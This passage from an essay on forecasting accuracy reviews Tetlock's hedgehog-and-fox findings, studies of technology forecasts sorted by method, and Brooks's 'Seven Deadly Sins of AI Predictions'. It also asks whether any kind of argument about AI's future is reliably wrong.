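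Thinking style did make a difference to accuracy. Tetlock called forecasters hedgehogs or foxes, after a Greek poet's line that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had used: "the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs applied a single idea to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible, while foxes used many sources and ideas and were less sure of themselves. Foxes did better than chance and occasionally beat the extrapolation rule, but hedgehogs did worse than chance.

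Hedgehogs especially tended to predict too much change. Begley mentions some who argued that an outcome was inevitable and made predictions that could be checked. Some believed that countries with many ethnic groups must break up, so they expected Canada to disintegrate. Others believed that involvement in a regional war always leads to a quagmire, and predicted that the first Gulf War would last twenty years and kill 50,000 Americans.

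Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes than foxes did. When an outcome surprised them, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount that probability theory required, and foxes by 59%. If they should have lowered their confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 74% and a typical fox at about 62%. LeCompte's review *Expert Political Judgment*, which has the same title as Tetlock's book, lists seven excuses that experts gave for wrong forecasts. One was that only the timing was wrong, as Kurzweil says of his near misses. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

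According to Begley, the experts whom the media favoured most were the least accurate. LeCompte reports a narrower finding, that prominence went with overconfidence. Neither finding shows that fame makes people worse at forecasting, because producers and editors may prefer confident guests. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. If so, overconfident people make a disproportionate share of the predictions that reach the public. The Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2007) goes further and says that the charismatic expert with a great story "is probably wrong". That is a useful warning but too strong as a rule about individuals.

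When experts imagined a possible future in detail, they thought it more likely, and their probabilities for competing outcomes could add up to well over 100%. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, so a long scenario such as *AI 2027* could be especially persuasive to open-minded readers, whether or not its forecasts are good.

There are two good objections to applying Tetlock's results to essays about technology. In *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan points out that the study left out questions that experts would have found too easy, so it is weak evidence about matters on which they agree. The economist John Cochrane, as Gardner and Tetlock recount in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), defended hedgehogs because they understand causes and are good at conditional forecasts. Essays are full of conditional forecasts, which the study did not capture.

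The book's results also come mostly from forecasts of one to five years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Political arrangements usually survive the next few years, so people who expect too much political change score poorly as forecasters. Since 2022, however, expecting a lot of change has led to better forecasts about AI. People whose one big idea was that larger models would keep improving did very well for four years, while a cautious forecaster who combined that idea with several reasons for delay would often have predicted too little progress.

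### Forecasts sorted by method

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) sorted forecasts by how people made them, which comes closer to testing arguments. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

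Carie Mullins, one of the paper's four authors, also wrote a longer study for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy, her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight methods did better than a theoretical random guess. But the team couldn't build a model that used the attributes to predict which forecasts would come true, so most of what separated good forecasts from bad ones was either chance or something the team had not recorded.

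Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts put events too late as often as too early. This contradicts the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. Famous failures such as Simon's are probably a big reason for that belief.

Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, doubts that we can conclude much from studies like this. He finds the comparison with random guesses unconvincing because it is hard to say what a random forecast of a new technology would be. He also notes that very few studies can show what made some forecasts more accurate. People use quantitative methods when they have figures, which they tend to have for things that change steadily, such as chip speed. Quantitative forecasts may therefore be more accurate partly because their subjects are easier to predict. Experts may likewise succeed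 often because they choose safer events to predict. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign different methods to the same questions.

Luu found that several futurists with poor records had relied on exponential trends, which seems to conflict with Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasters who used quantitative methods did best. The most likely explanation is that these futurists took a trend in one quantity as evidence about much of human life. Patrick Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, but most people had no use for more than one or two.

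### Three lists of faults

Armstrong and Sotala proposed the broadest classification of arguments about AI. It has six classes:

- causal models
- trends with no causal model behind them
- the "outside view", which groups similar cases and expects the next one to follow the same pattern
- philosophical arguments
- the authority of experts
- the authority of non-experts

They hoped eventually to find out how reliable each class was, but their 2012 paper didn't test this.

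After grading the futurists, Luu faulted them for applying one or two big ideas to everything, knowing their subjects only at the level of "cocktail party" conversation, and being far too certain, especially about exponential growth. They also treated a favourite technology as a cure for every problem. The physicist Michio Kaku, for example, expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 and fibre optics to survive, apparently because he thought of only fibre optics as a quantum technology.

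The people with better records knew their subjects in detail. In the 1990s Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system. When Luu joined Google in 2013, the company's internal data made it fairly obvious that outsiders were missing several trends, such as the move to mobile phones. But inside knowledge wasn't always enough. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who had equally good information, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

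Rodney Brooks published the best-known list in 2017, in an essay for MIT Technology Review called "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions".

1. People overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.
2. They imagine a future technology so powerful that, like magic, it has no limits anyone could argue about.
3. They see a program do one task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do that task.
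4. They use words such as "learn", which cover many different abilities, as if each had one meaning.
5. They assume that exponential growth will continue.
6. They imagine one new machine arriving suddenly in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as in a Hollywood film.
7. They expect people and companies to adopt new systems much faster than they do.

His example of the fifth sin was the iPod, whose storage on a $400 model grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had then doubled every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth slowed once the devices could hold anybody's music collection.

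Brooks's list would have helped a reader in 2017 a great deal with driverless cars but much less with language models, because nearly all of it warns against expecting too much. Only half of the first item covers the opposite mistake. The third item has held up best, since a model's success in mathematics is still a poor guide to its competence elsewhere.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for other people's mistakes. Luu describes the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who examined why earlier futurists had failed and concluded that most had overestimated social change and underestimated technological progress, particularly in spaceflight. O'Neill adjusted for this and predicted that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with new ones under construction every year.

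### Whether any of them reliably fails

We can't say that any kind of argument is reliably wrong, because nobody knows how often each kind failed among all the times people used it, or whether other arguments about the same subjects failed less often. The cases in the table are mostly famous, and many became famous because they were strikingly wrong. Few people remember correct but ordinary predictions, such as an engineer's prediction in 1975 that computers would be cheaper in 1980.

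Most essays also combine several arguments. Vinge extended a hardware trend to a threshold, added Good's feedback loop and concluded that nobody could prevent the result. If superhuman intelligence has not arrived by 2030, the end of his wider range, a grader could blame any of these arguments. A correct prediction doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, either. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their files online, but he reasoned that they would otherwise need thousands of floppy disks, when disks with fifty times the capacity were already common.

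The verdicts in the table depend on when they are made. In 2019, predictions based on Good's loop would have had decades of missed dates and no measured acceleration to support them, and arguments that neural networks could never handle language would have looked quite strong. Progress in one technology has since changed both verdicts, so they are not independent evidence.

The distinction between measured and unmeasured trends is especially easy to abuse, because a grader can always decide that a failed forecast went beyond the data. To grade fairly, the grader has to classify the forecast before considering its outcome, by checking whether anyone published figures for the thing predicted and whether the forecaster extended those figures.

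None of these studies sorted essays by kind of argument before the outcomes were known. Tetlock came closest, because he used a questionnaire to measure how people thought instead of inferring it from their results. A direct test could use Elon University's collection of internet predictions. One group of readers would classify the arguments without looking up what happened, and another would grade the predictions without seeing the arguments. If 30% of the predictions based on one kind of argument came true and 45% of those based on another did, the researchers would need about 160 checkable predictions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

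"Reliably wrong" is therefore too strong for any of the six. The strongest candidate is a forecast that gives a date for a large social effect and rests only on what a machine can do. Wiener, the Triple Revolution committee and Hinton all made such forecasts, decades apart and about different machines, and all three forecasts failed. There is good reason to expect this, because every stage between the machine and the effect has to go right. But three failures that people remember don't show how often such forecasts fail, and AI may yet turn out to have caused much of the shortfall in white-collar jobs.

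Looking for an argument's missing premise is more useful than dismissing all arguments of its kind. Hinton assumed that a radiologist's job consists mainly of reading scans. Anyone could have checked this in 2016 against the Vancouver study, published three years earlier, in which radiologists spent most of their time on other work.
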